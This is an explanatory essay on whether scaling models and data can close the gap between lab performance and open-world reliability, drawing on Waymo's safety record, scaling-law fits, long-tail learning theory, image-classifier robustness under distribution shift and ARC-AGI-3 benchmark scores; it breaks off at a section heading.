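# Can scale alone close the gap between training performance and open-world reliability?

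## What the question asks

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and they usually work better on cases that resemble those examples than on others. This difference hardly shows in the laboratory, where the test questions come from the same source as the training data. It matters much more when a system is used in streets, homes or offices, where unfamiliar situations keep arising. Developers have improved these systems largely by using bigger models, more data and more computing power. It is still disputed whether such scaling is enough to make a system dependable outside the laboratory, or whether some failures persist at any scale. The answer also matters for AI safety, because many plans for well-behaved AI involve training good behaviour in some situations and relying on it in others.

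The record of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, shows both sides of the gap. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from every freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). These facts are compatible because a high score applies to the conditions and type of failure it measures. The human benchmark behind the 95% excludes freeways. The eleven closed-lane incidents in October and early November listed in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) caused no collision or injury, according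 to the company, so they don't count as crashes.

### Distributions, tails and reliability

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system's training data came from, including how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is any difference between that distribution and the situations the system meets in use, so a change in frequency alone counts. For example, a self-driving car trained on logs in which one mile in ten was driven at night faces a distribution shift if it then works only at night, even though it meets no new kinds of situations.

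An *open world* is a setting in which nobody can list in advance every situation a system will meet. Traditional machine learning instead makes what *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) calls the closed-world assumption, that the possible classes of input are all known at the start and stay fixed. Openness is different from complexity, since chess is enormously complex but entirely closed, while an ordinary kitchen is open. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the same point about the environments people live in, where true novelty is possible.

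The *long tail* consists of the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what happens, or of the risk. How much of driving belongs to it depends on the definition. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for challenging scenes, such as difficult junctions, construction sites, and animals or furniture on the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left some two thousand miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses a much broader definition. It ranks driving situations by how common they are, sets aside the most common ones that together cover 80% of a reference data set, and treats the rest as tail, so even driving at night qualifies. Averages mislead because a car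 that handled every ordinary mile perfectly and failed on every tail mile would still score 99.97% under the stricter definition.

Engineers therefore separate accuracy from *reliability*. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, defines reliability, following an international standard, as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Reliability can be expressed as the probability that a system behaves acceptably every time over a stated set of conditions.

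The words "every time" make a large difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave language models easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they got all sixteen tries at a group right only 80.5% to 92.4% of the time. The "stated set of conditions" matters as much. Waymo's interim remedy for the closed-lane fault, as Rivers describes it, is to keep the cars off freeways, which makes the service more reliable without making the driving software any better at closed lanes.

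Some researchers define reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means limiting the harm a failure causes. They argue, with good reason, that an agent that always fails on the same known tasks is easier to work with than one that fails equally often but at random. A single probability of failure hides that difference, so anyone deciding how much failure to accept also has to consider severity and predictability.

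### Four kinds of difficulty

People who disagree about scale often have different failures in mind. An input can be unfamiliar in at least four ways, and more data won't necessarily help equally with all of them.

Some cases are rare but familiar, meaning that the data contain a few examples of them. Closed freeway lanes are one such case. Construction is one of the eleven categories into which Xu and colleagues sort Waymo's logs, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 drives into highway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). More data could help with cases like these, since a log a hundred times longer holds about a hundred times as many closed lanes.

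A system can also fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Traffic police and blocked views are both common, and the trouble came from the combination. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) cites earlier work on software failures that depend on particular combinations and orderings of otherwise ordinary events. No data set can list every combination. Thirty yes-or-no conditions (rain, darkness, a cyclist ahead, a missing lane marking and so on) already give more than a billion, and many of them will be absent from even a very large log. A system can handle the missing ones only if it has learned the parts in a form it can recombine. People do this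 without effort. *Causality in the human niche* gives the example of a balloon falling on a porcupine, which hardly anyone has seen but whose result everyone can predict.

A wholly new situation includes something absent from the training data. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defined novel situations as those that violate an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports this definition and illustrates it with a version of Monopoly in which Boardwalk is its own colour group, so its owner can build there immediately without buying another property. A player who understands the rules will notice this opportunity, but one who has only memorised good moves from ordinary games probably won't. *When Successful Strategies Fail* stresses that such novelty is relative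 to the agent and its task. For example, trams may be new to a self-driving car from one city but familiar to one from another.

The rarity of a failure offers no protection when an opponent chooses the inputs. If a system fails on one input in a billion, the flaw is close to harmless in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can send it a thousand times a day. NIST accordingly discusses adversarial examples under security, and Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements. A fall in failures per million miles is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

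### What counts as scale alone

*Scale alone* means more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more computing power and more data of the same kind, with the same training method and with nobody seeking out failures to fix them one class at a time. The definition excludes much of what developers actually do:

- *targeted data*, meaning examples that they collect or generate because the system fails on that kind of case
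- simulation of known failures
- extra sensors
- hand-written rules
- human helpers who advise the system or take over when it is stuck
- safety training, which rewards a model for approved behaviour

These measures often work, and engineers have good reason to keep using them. The question excludes them because most require somebody to know what is going wrong, and no list of what can go wrong in an open world is ever complete. If scale alone were enough, a system would be reliable without anyone having to identify its possible failures.

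The line is harder to draw than the definition suggests. If a data set becomes a hundred times larger but is gathered the same way, a scene that turns up once in a million miles may go from one example to a hundred. Scenes that were missing start to appear, so the data become more varied even though nobody aimed for variety. Growth usually changes the source too. A taxi company that wants more miles opens in new cities, and a language-model developer that wants more text looks for it in new places. This widens the training distribution, so it includes rare examples of situations it previously lacked.

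One workable way to distinguish scale from targeted data is to ask whether the system's failures determined which data was included. A fleet's complete log counts as scale, but work-zone recordings selected from that log because the cars drive badly in work zones count as targeted data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) makes roughly this comparison between a driving model given 10,000 randomly chosen extra examples and versions given extra long-tail data, real or synthetic. Commercial records seldom allow such a clean comparison, because the companies collect more data and fix known faults at the same time.

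The condition about the training method also has borderline cases. In *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether agents will improve across the board through general methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or whether each weakness will need its own painstaking work. Such general methods fall outside the strict definition of scale alone, but they are much closer to it in spirit than a rule about traffic cones, because they do not depend on anyone naming the failure beforehand.

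### Three possible answers

The gap may close enough for a developer with a realistic budget to reach the reliability the job requires. It may keep shrinking, but so slowly that reaching a useful level would take more data than anyone could collect. Or it may stop shrinking at a failure rate that no further increase of the same kind can lower, perhaps because the data never contain information the system needs.

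Over a short range of data these can look alike. The invented figures below give failures per 10,000 actions for three systems that start out equal.

| Data, relative to today | Gap closes | Shrinks too slowly | Stops at a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × | 76 | 72 | 70 |
| 10 × | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 × | 16 | 25 | 31 |
| 1,000 × | 3.2 | 13 | 24 |
| 10,000 × | 0.4 | 6.3 | 22 |

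The slowly shrinking system halves its failures with each tenfold increase in data. The system whose gap closes benefits more from each tenfold increase than from the one before. The last system's failures approach 20 but never fall below it.

A developer who has seen only the first three rows cannot tell which system is which. In a test of 10,000 actions, chance typically moves a failure count of about 70 by eight or nine in either direction, which is more than the difference between the columns at three times the data. At 10,000 times the data, the worst system fails more than fifty times as often as the best. A failure rate that has fallen steadily so far is therefore compatible with all three answers. An apparent levelling-off is also weak evidence, because a slow decline looks much like a floor on an ordinary graph. To distinguish the three answers, the developer would need measurements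 over a wide range of data quantities or some understanding of why the failures happen.

### How much reliability is enough

Whether a given curve closes the gap quickly enough depends on the reliability required, which depends on the use. A system that acts 1,000 times a day fails ten times a day at 99% success, once a day at 99.9%, and about once in 1,000 days, a little under three years, at 99.9999%. Running more copies multiplies the failures. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars. If each car made 1,000 decisions a day that could go wrong (an invented figure), the fleet would have nearly 45,000 failures a day at 99% success, about 4,500 at 99.9%, and four or five at 99.9999%.

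Ten failures a day may be acceptable in a program that suggests code to a programmer who reads every line. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such tools, whose output somebody reviews, from systems that act unattended, and they think high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. The US aviation regulator has a stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which leaves out less serious errors. Severity varies among the failures of AI agents too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most are benign and a few are disastrous. An office might tolerate ten clumsy emails a day but not one deleted database in ten years, so a single success rate can't express what a user needs.

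Rabanser and colleagues also expect each further nine, from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the one before. If "as hard" means the same multiple of data, each nine takes the slowly shrinking system in the table about 2,100 times as much data. Getting from 99% to 99.9999% adds four nines and would take roughly 20 trillion times today's amount, which no one will ever collect. Reaching 99.5% would take the same system only ten times today's amount.

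## Why rare cases are learned slowly

In the invented table above, each extra nine of reliability costs the slowly shrinking system about 2,100 times as much data. That price follows from a single number, the exponent of its scaling law. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to measured errors, to relate them to the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, gives the usual form. Written for data, it is:

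error = E + A / T^a

T is the amount of training data, A is a constant, and E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited data. E is large for text prediction because nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. The *scaling exponent* a sets how fast the error above E shrinks as T grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this excess error falls along a straight line with steepness a.

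Dividing the excess by 100 requires multiplying the data by 100^(1/a), where a is the exponent. That means 100 times the data with an exponent of 1, 10,000 times with 0.5, about 14 million times with 0.28, and 10^20 times with 0.1. No budget could cover the last increase. With an exponent of 0.1, a company that began with one mile of driving would need 10^20 miles, about 370 billion times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The slowly shrinking system in the table has an exponent of 0.30.

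### Measured exponents

The best-known measurements are of a language model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computing power, so doubling the parameters lowered it by only 5%.

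Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with an irreducible term:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their predictions. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With that data exponent, cutting the excess loss a hundredfold requires about 300,000 times the data.

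Kaplan and colleagues' exponents are much smaller, probably in part because their formula has no irreducible term. In the corrected Chinchilla fit for a very large model, raising the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the total loss from 2.28 to 2.01, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05. The excess over the irreducible term falls from 0.46 to 0.20, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.37. Both exponents describe the same improvement, so an exponent means little unless one knows whether it refers to the total loss or to the excess.

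### The simplest long-tail model

Even an exponent of 0.37 is small by the standards of ordinary statistics. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters should show an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on how error is measured. To get smaller exponents, Hutter assumes a world with infinitely many kinds of case and a learner that only memorises. The learner answers correctly on any case it has seen at least once and fails on every other.

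We assume the i-th most common case occurs with probability p_i proportional to i^(−b), where b is greater than 1. This is a Zipf distribution, named after the linguist who found a similar pattern in word frequencies. A smaller b gives the distribution a heavier tail, so rare cases together account for a larger share of occurrences.

The chance that T examples have all missed case i is (1 − p_i)^T. If case i then comes up, the learner fails, so its expected error is the sum of p_i (1 − p_i)^T over all cases. For a case much more common than one in T, the factor (1 − p_i)^T is practically zero, and for a much rarer case it is practically one. The error is therefore roughly the combined probability of all cases rarer than one in T. These are the cases beyond some rank r, and since r^(−b) must be about 1/T, r is about T^(1/b). The combined probability of everything beyond rank r is proportional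 to r^(−(b−1)). Putting in the value of r gives:

error ∝ T^(−(b−1)/b)

With b = 2, for example, the tenth most common case has a probability of 0.6%, the hundredth 0.006% and the thousandth 0.00006%. After 10,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the tenth, has a little under an even chance of having seen the hundredth, and has almost certainly not seen the thousandth. It fails on about 0.7% of new examples. A hundred times as much data divides this error by 10, to 0.07%. With b = 1.25, the exponent is only 0.2, and the same increase in data divides the error by 2.5. Most of the new data repeats cases that the learner has already seen.

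The result assumes that there are infinitely many kinds. If the number is finite, the learner eventually meets nearly all of them, and its error then falls exponentially. Hutter found signs of this in the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once, and the learning curve followed a power law for a while before dropping faster. A memorising learner can therefore master a closed world given enough time, but its error in an open world continues to fall only as a power law.

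Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that good learners have to memorise a good deal, which makes pure memorising a less crude stand-in for a neural network than it may seem. He treats each class in a data set as a mixture of subpopulations, as pictures of birds are a mixture of species, angles and backgrounds. When a training set of n examples contains only one member of a subpopulation (a one-off), the learner can't tell whether it is an outlier that will almost never recur or belongs to a group that makes up about one in n of future cases. In a long-tailed distribution such groups add up to a sizeable share of cases, so the learner does best to memorise every one-off. In an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

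Some evidence for this comes from training methods that protect privacy by preventing a model from memorising individual examples. Feldman cites a model trained this way that reached 82.7% accuracy on a standard set of house-number photographs, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without the protection. Such methods also disturb training in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

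### Noise from common cases

In Hutter's model, one example of a case is enough to learn it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that a neural network needs far more, because common cases interfere with rare ones. Both work for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), published the same day, presents Mobileye's in-house tool for finding classes of failure as a way around the problem.

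Their argument starts from driving situations that have several acceptable answers, which are common. A driver behind a slow lorry may brake or overtake, and a recording shows only what one driver did. Networks usually learn from such recordings by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which nudges the parameters after each example or small batch in the direction that would have reduced the error. Even if the network already correctly rates braking and overtaking as equally likely, each new recording nudges it towards whatever that driver chose. These nudges average out to zero, but their sum drifts, like the surplus of heads over tails in a long run of coin tosses. After T steps, it has typically drifted a distance proportional to the square root of T.

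A rare case with one right answer always nudges the network the same way. If its probability is p, it has come up about pT times after T steps, so its signal has a strength of about pT. The stray nudges from common cases spread over d directions, where d is the dimension of the input, so only about √(T/d) of noise falls in the direction that matters for this rare case. The ratio of signal to noise is then p√(Td). The network can learn the case once this ratio reaches about 1, which happens after a number of steps on the order of:

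T = 1 / (d p^2)

If d is 100 and the case turns up once in 100,000 examples, it first appears after about 100,000 steps on average, but the network needs about 100 million steps, or about a thousand occurrences of the case, to learn it.

To get from one case to the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason as in the simpler model. After T steps, the rarest cases the network has learned have a probability of about 1/√(dT), where a memorising learner would have got down to 1/T. The square root of T takes the place of T, which halves the exponent:

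error ∝ T^(−(b−1)/(2b))

Halving the exponent squares the price of any given improvement.

| b | Exponent if one example is enough | Data for a hundredfold cut | Exponent with noise | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 10^4 times | 0.25 | 10^8 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 10^6 times | 0.17 | 10^12 times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 10^10 times | 0.10 | 10^20 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe b = 2 as a moderate tail, like that of natural language, and b = 1.25 as a heavier one. They conclude that for an end-to-end system, which learns the whole path from sensor input to driving decision, collecting more recordings is too slow a way to achieve safety.

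### Problems with the argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the wrong measured exponent in support of their theory. They attribute a figure of under 0.1 to the Chinchilla law and note that b = 1.25 reproduces it, but the Chinchilla exponent for data is 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one. Figures under 0.1 match those of Kaplan and colleagues, which describe the whole loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that cutting the loss from 10^-2 to 10^-6 takes about 10^40 times more parameters and data, while an exponent of 0.28 implies about 10^14 times more data. An increase of 10^14 is also out of reach, so the mistake weakens the evidence for their theory more than it weakens their practical warning.

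The values of b are also doubtful. Neither post measures b for driving, and 1.25 seems to have been chosen because it yields the exponent that needed explaining. The comparison of b = 2 with language doesn't fit word counts. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives an exponent of about 1 for the fall in word frequency. Both long-tail formulas break down at b = 1, and just above it they predict almost no improvement from more data. Language models do improve with more data, so single-word frequency can't be the tail that governs their learning, at least not in the way these formulas describe.

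Failure rates need not fall with the same exponent as language-model loss. The loss is an average over every token of a text. It can fall because a model becomes more confident in answers that were already right, which leaves the number of failures unchanged. It can also fall very little while a small shift in probabilities turns many wrong answers into right ones. A self-driving system's failures might therefore decline faster or more slowly than any language model's loss, and the only way to find out is to measure the failures directly.

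Under the noise mechanism, the data contain enough information to learn rare cases quickly, but plain SGD on shared parameters extracts it slowly. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction, each rare case is a fixed input with a fixed label, so Hutter's memorising learner would master it after one sighting, however noisy the common cases were. Hutter also examined noisy labels and found that they leave the exponent for Zipf-distributed data unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's phrase "fundamental information-theoretic limits" therefore doesn't fit their construction, because it would mean that the data contain too little information for faster learning. A better training method might do much better on the same recordings.

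Even for plain SGD, the derivation is closer to a sketch than a proof, and it covers a network with only one hidden layer. In the appendix's ideal solution, the hidden units that handle rare cases switch off for every common example. A unit gets no update from an example that leaves it switched off, so noise from common examples would stop affecting it. The slow rate therefore requires these units to keep responding to common examples for much of training, and the appendix doesn't show that they do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse.

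The penalty also depends on d. It applies only to cases rarer than one in d, because for more common cases the wait for a first sighting is the longer of the two. The formula for the error assumes that d stays fixed as the data grow. If d rose in proportion to T, the penalty would disappear and the exponent would return to (b−1)/b. Developers do enlarge their models along with their data, but it's unclear what corresponds to d in a large modern network.

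SGD and a power law in the data don't always produce slow learning, either. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that when a shallow network learns many signals at once, with strengths that fall off as i^(−s), the loss falls with an exponent of (2s−1)/s, which is 1.2 for s = 1.25. Signals that are weak but always present are easier to learn from than cases that rarely appear, so this doesn't refute the Mobileye formula. It does show that the predicted learning speed depends heavily on how a theorist models the tail.

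### Where real exponents come from

The Mobileye argument is one of several recent attempts to explain the measured exponents. The others differ on whether heavy tails are responsible at all. The usual view is that a power law in the loss reflects a power law in the data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make this view precise enough to predict exponents before any fitting. They measure how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context grows, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. A model can exploit a distant correlation only if it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so more data lets the model use longer stretches of text. The predicted scaling exponent is the first rate divided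 by twice the second. For a collection of simple children's stories it is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, and for Wikipedia articles it is about 0.141. Models trained from scratch on these texts improved at rates consistent with the predictions.

The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the Mobileye formula, because in both theories a weak signal has to rise above noise that grows or shrinks with a square root. But learning is slow here because long-range connections in ordinary text are weak, rather than because certain cases are rare. Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory on useful contexts of a few tens of tokens and leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

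A long tail of rare tokens may slow the gains from extra parameters as well as those from extra data. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a very simple language model that predicts each token from the one before it and must represent its whole vocabulary in a limited number of dimensions. When token frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the model's excess error falls as a power law in the number of dimensions, and experiments on real text closely match the predicted curves.

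Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities, and depends little on the tail. As predictions become sharper, the training signal weakens in a way that makes the loss fall with an exponent of about 1/3 for almost any data. Heavy tails would then change the constant A but not the exponent. In four models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the fitted exponents for training time were between 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also finds losses falling with exponents close to 1/3 and explains them without a power law in the data.

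The two accounts may describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which depend on the statistics of the text, apply early on, and that an exponent of 1/3 applies once predictions have become sharp. If they are right, the exponent of a well-trained model does not depend on how heavy the tail is, so it cannot be used to choose b. Even with an exponent of 1/3, a hundredfold cut in the excess loss would take a million times the data, or 10^12 times the computing power if developers enlarge the model and the data together. Because the loss is an average over all text, it could keep falling at this rate while predictions of the rarest text improved much more slowly.

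None of these theories justifies extrapolating over ten or twenty orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating any fitted law as a local description, because the slope can differ between ranges of size and data.

### What rare cases share with common ones

The long-tail models of Hutter and of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both assume that a memorising learner gains nothing on one rare case from having seen another. This assumption matters more than the details of noise or softmax. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow arbitrary labels for the rare cases and suggest choosing them independently at random, so a network that knew a thousand of them would still have to guess the next. Feldman makes the milder assumption that, for a significant share of cases, a learner can't predict the answer well without having seen an example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization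 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data sets.

Rare cases on the road often share features with more familiar ones. A car that stops for deer, dogs and horses has learned most of what it needs to stop for a cow. An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose driving consisted of 1,000 kinds of object in 1,000 kinds of setting, making a million equally common combinations. After 7,000 random examples, a learner that memorises combinations has seen 0.7% of them and fails on the rest. A learner that can treat the object and the setting separately has seen nearly every object and nearly every setting, so it can handle 99.8% of the combinations.

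The long-tail formulas still apply to the second learner, but p is now the frequency of the rarest necessary part. In the example, each part appears once in 1,000 examples, while each combination appears once in a million. Because the number of steps in the Mobileye formula is proportional to 1/p^2, that difference alone would cut the number of steps by a factor of a million.

The right response to some combinations can't be worked out from their parts. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, what a car has learned about red lights gives the wrong answer, and the car must have learned separately that the officer takes precedence. Such exceptions have to be learned one by one, which takes roughly as many examples as it would for a learner that only memorises. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that rare examples,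 once memorised, can serve as parts for handling new combinations. If so, a single recording of an odd event may be useful well beyond the scene it shows.

Hutter acknowledges that a learner that generalises would group cases differently as its data grew, and that this would change the scaling. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, too limited to explain the success of modern language and vision models. How slowly a system learns its rare cases therefore depends on how much it can work out about each one from other cases. Counting how often each scene occurs doesn't measure this, because two systems trained on the same recordings may differ in how much they carry over from one case to another.

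## How models handle unfamiliar and hostile inputs as they grow

Tests on inputs outside the training distribution show how much of what a system has learned carries over to new cases. Some inputs differ only mildly from the training data, like photographs from another camera. Others set a task with rules the system has never seen, or come from an opponent trying to make it fail. Larger models handle mild differences and new tasks better, though size is seldom the main reason. They improve much less reliably against opponents.

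### Shifted data

Most of the evidence on mild shifts comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "strawberry" or "fire engine". Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and test them on other ImageNet pictures and on pictures from elsewhere. Accuracy is nearly always lower on the pictures from elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that the size of this drop is predictable. It compared classifiers on variants of ImageNet and of a smaller photo collection, satellite images, wildlife camera pictures and a synthetic task of judging an object's position. On most of these, accuracy on shifted data rose in step with accuracy on familiar data, whatever the classifier's architecture, training set size or training time.

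The relation is close to a straight line on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Suppose, for illustration, that shifted data costs every classifier half a standard deviation on this scale:

| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Gap in percentage points | Failures on shifted data for each failure on familiar data |
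|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The gap almost disappears in percentage points, but the ratio of the failure rate on unfamiliar data to the rate on familiar data more than doubles. A developer who tested only on familiar data would therefore underestimate the failure rate on unfamiliar data by a growing factor as the classifier improved. Lines measured in practice have other slopes and starting points. Miller and colleagues also found that the relation is weaker for some shifts, including some artificial image distortions and a set of tissue slides.

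A classifier that improves along this line has become better in general, without becoming any better at coping with the shift itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

In the example above, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data and 85% on shifted data would have an effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques for making classifiers robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap open.

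OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, went much further above the line. It matched a standard classifier on ImageNet, at 76.2%, but recognised 60.2% of a set of sketches of the same kinds of object, compared with 25.2% for the standard classifier. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this gain: the amount of data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time, and the training objective. Variety explained most of the gain, and the other four, including the amount of data, contributed little or nothing.

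Later work supports this explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separated a web-scale image collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings. Training CLIP models on the photographs alone removed much of their advantage on renditions. CLIP was good at sketches largely because it had seen many sketches. Collecting images widely is a good solution for someone who needs to recognise sketches, and it worked without anyone first identifying sketches as a weakness. But it works by making unfamiliar inputs familiar, so it can't be expected to help with things that the web doesn't show.

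The variety of the data matters partly because of *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and on tests that resemble them, for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Training on scans from a hundred other hospitals might have discouraged this shortcut, but a hundred times more scans from the same hospitals would not have, because the shortcut works there.

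If shortcuts are common, a classifier that exploits them better should sometimes do worse on shifted data, yet accuracy on familiar and shifted data tends to rise together. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that a shifted test set mixes many sorts of picture, so its average can hide such failures. Within several widely used test sets, they found large, coherent groups of pictures on which classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. The linear trend reported by Miller and colleagues still describes the average, but it doesn't guarantee that every class of failure shrinks as a model improves.

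### Games with unknown rules

Recognising a sketch of a strawberry is still a familiar task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games launched in March 2026, is meant to contain tasks that no one could have practised. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable symbols. The designers treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on first sight. The games that count towards official scores are secret and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

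The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)^2

The human figure comes from one of the better players in the test group. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as that player would score 25%, and one that needed 20% more would score 69%. Later levels carry more weight, so an agent that matched the player on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 7%. In March 2026 the four leading models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they rarely managed even the introductory levels with reasonable efficiency.

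Scores then rose very quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives 70.3% and 100% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and 81.2% according to Faisal.

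| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.2% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | not reported |

The standard setup keeps only any notes the model writes for itself from one move to the next. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models also keeps their internal reasoning and condenses long histories.

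### How much of the rise is due to scale

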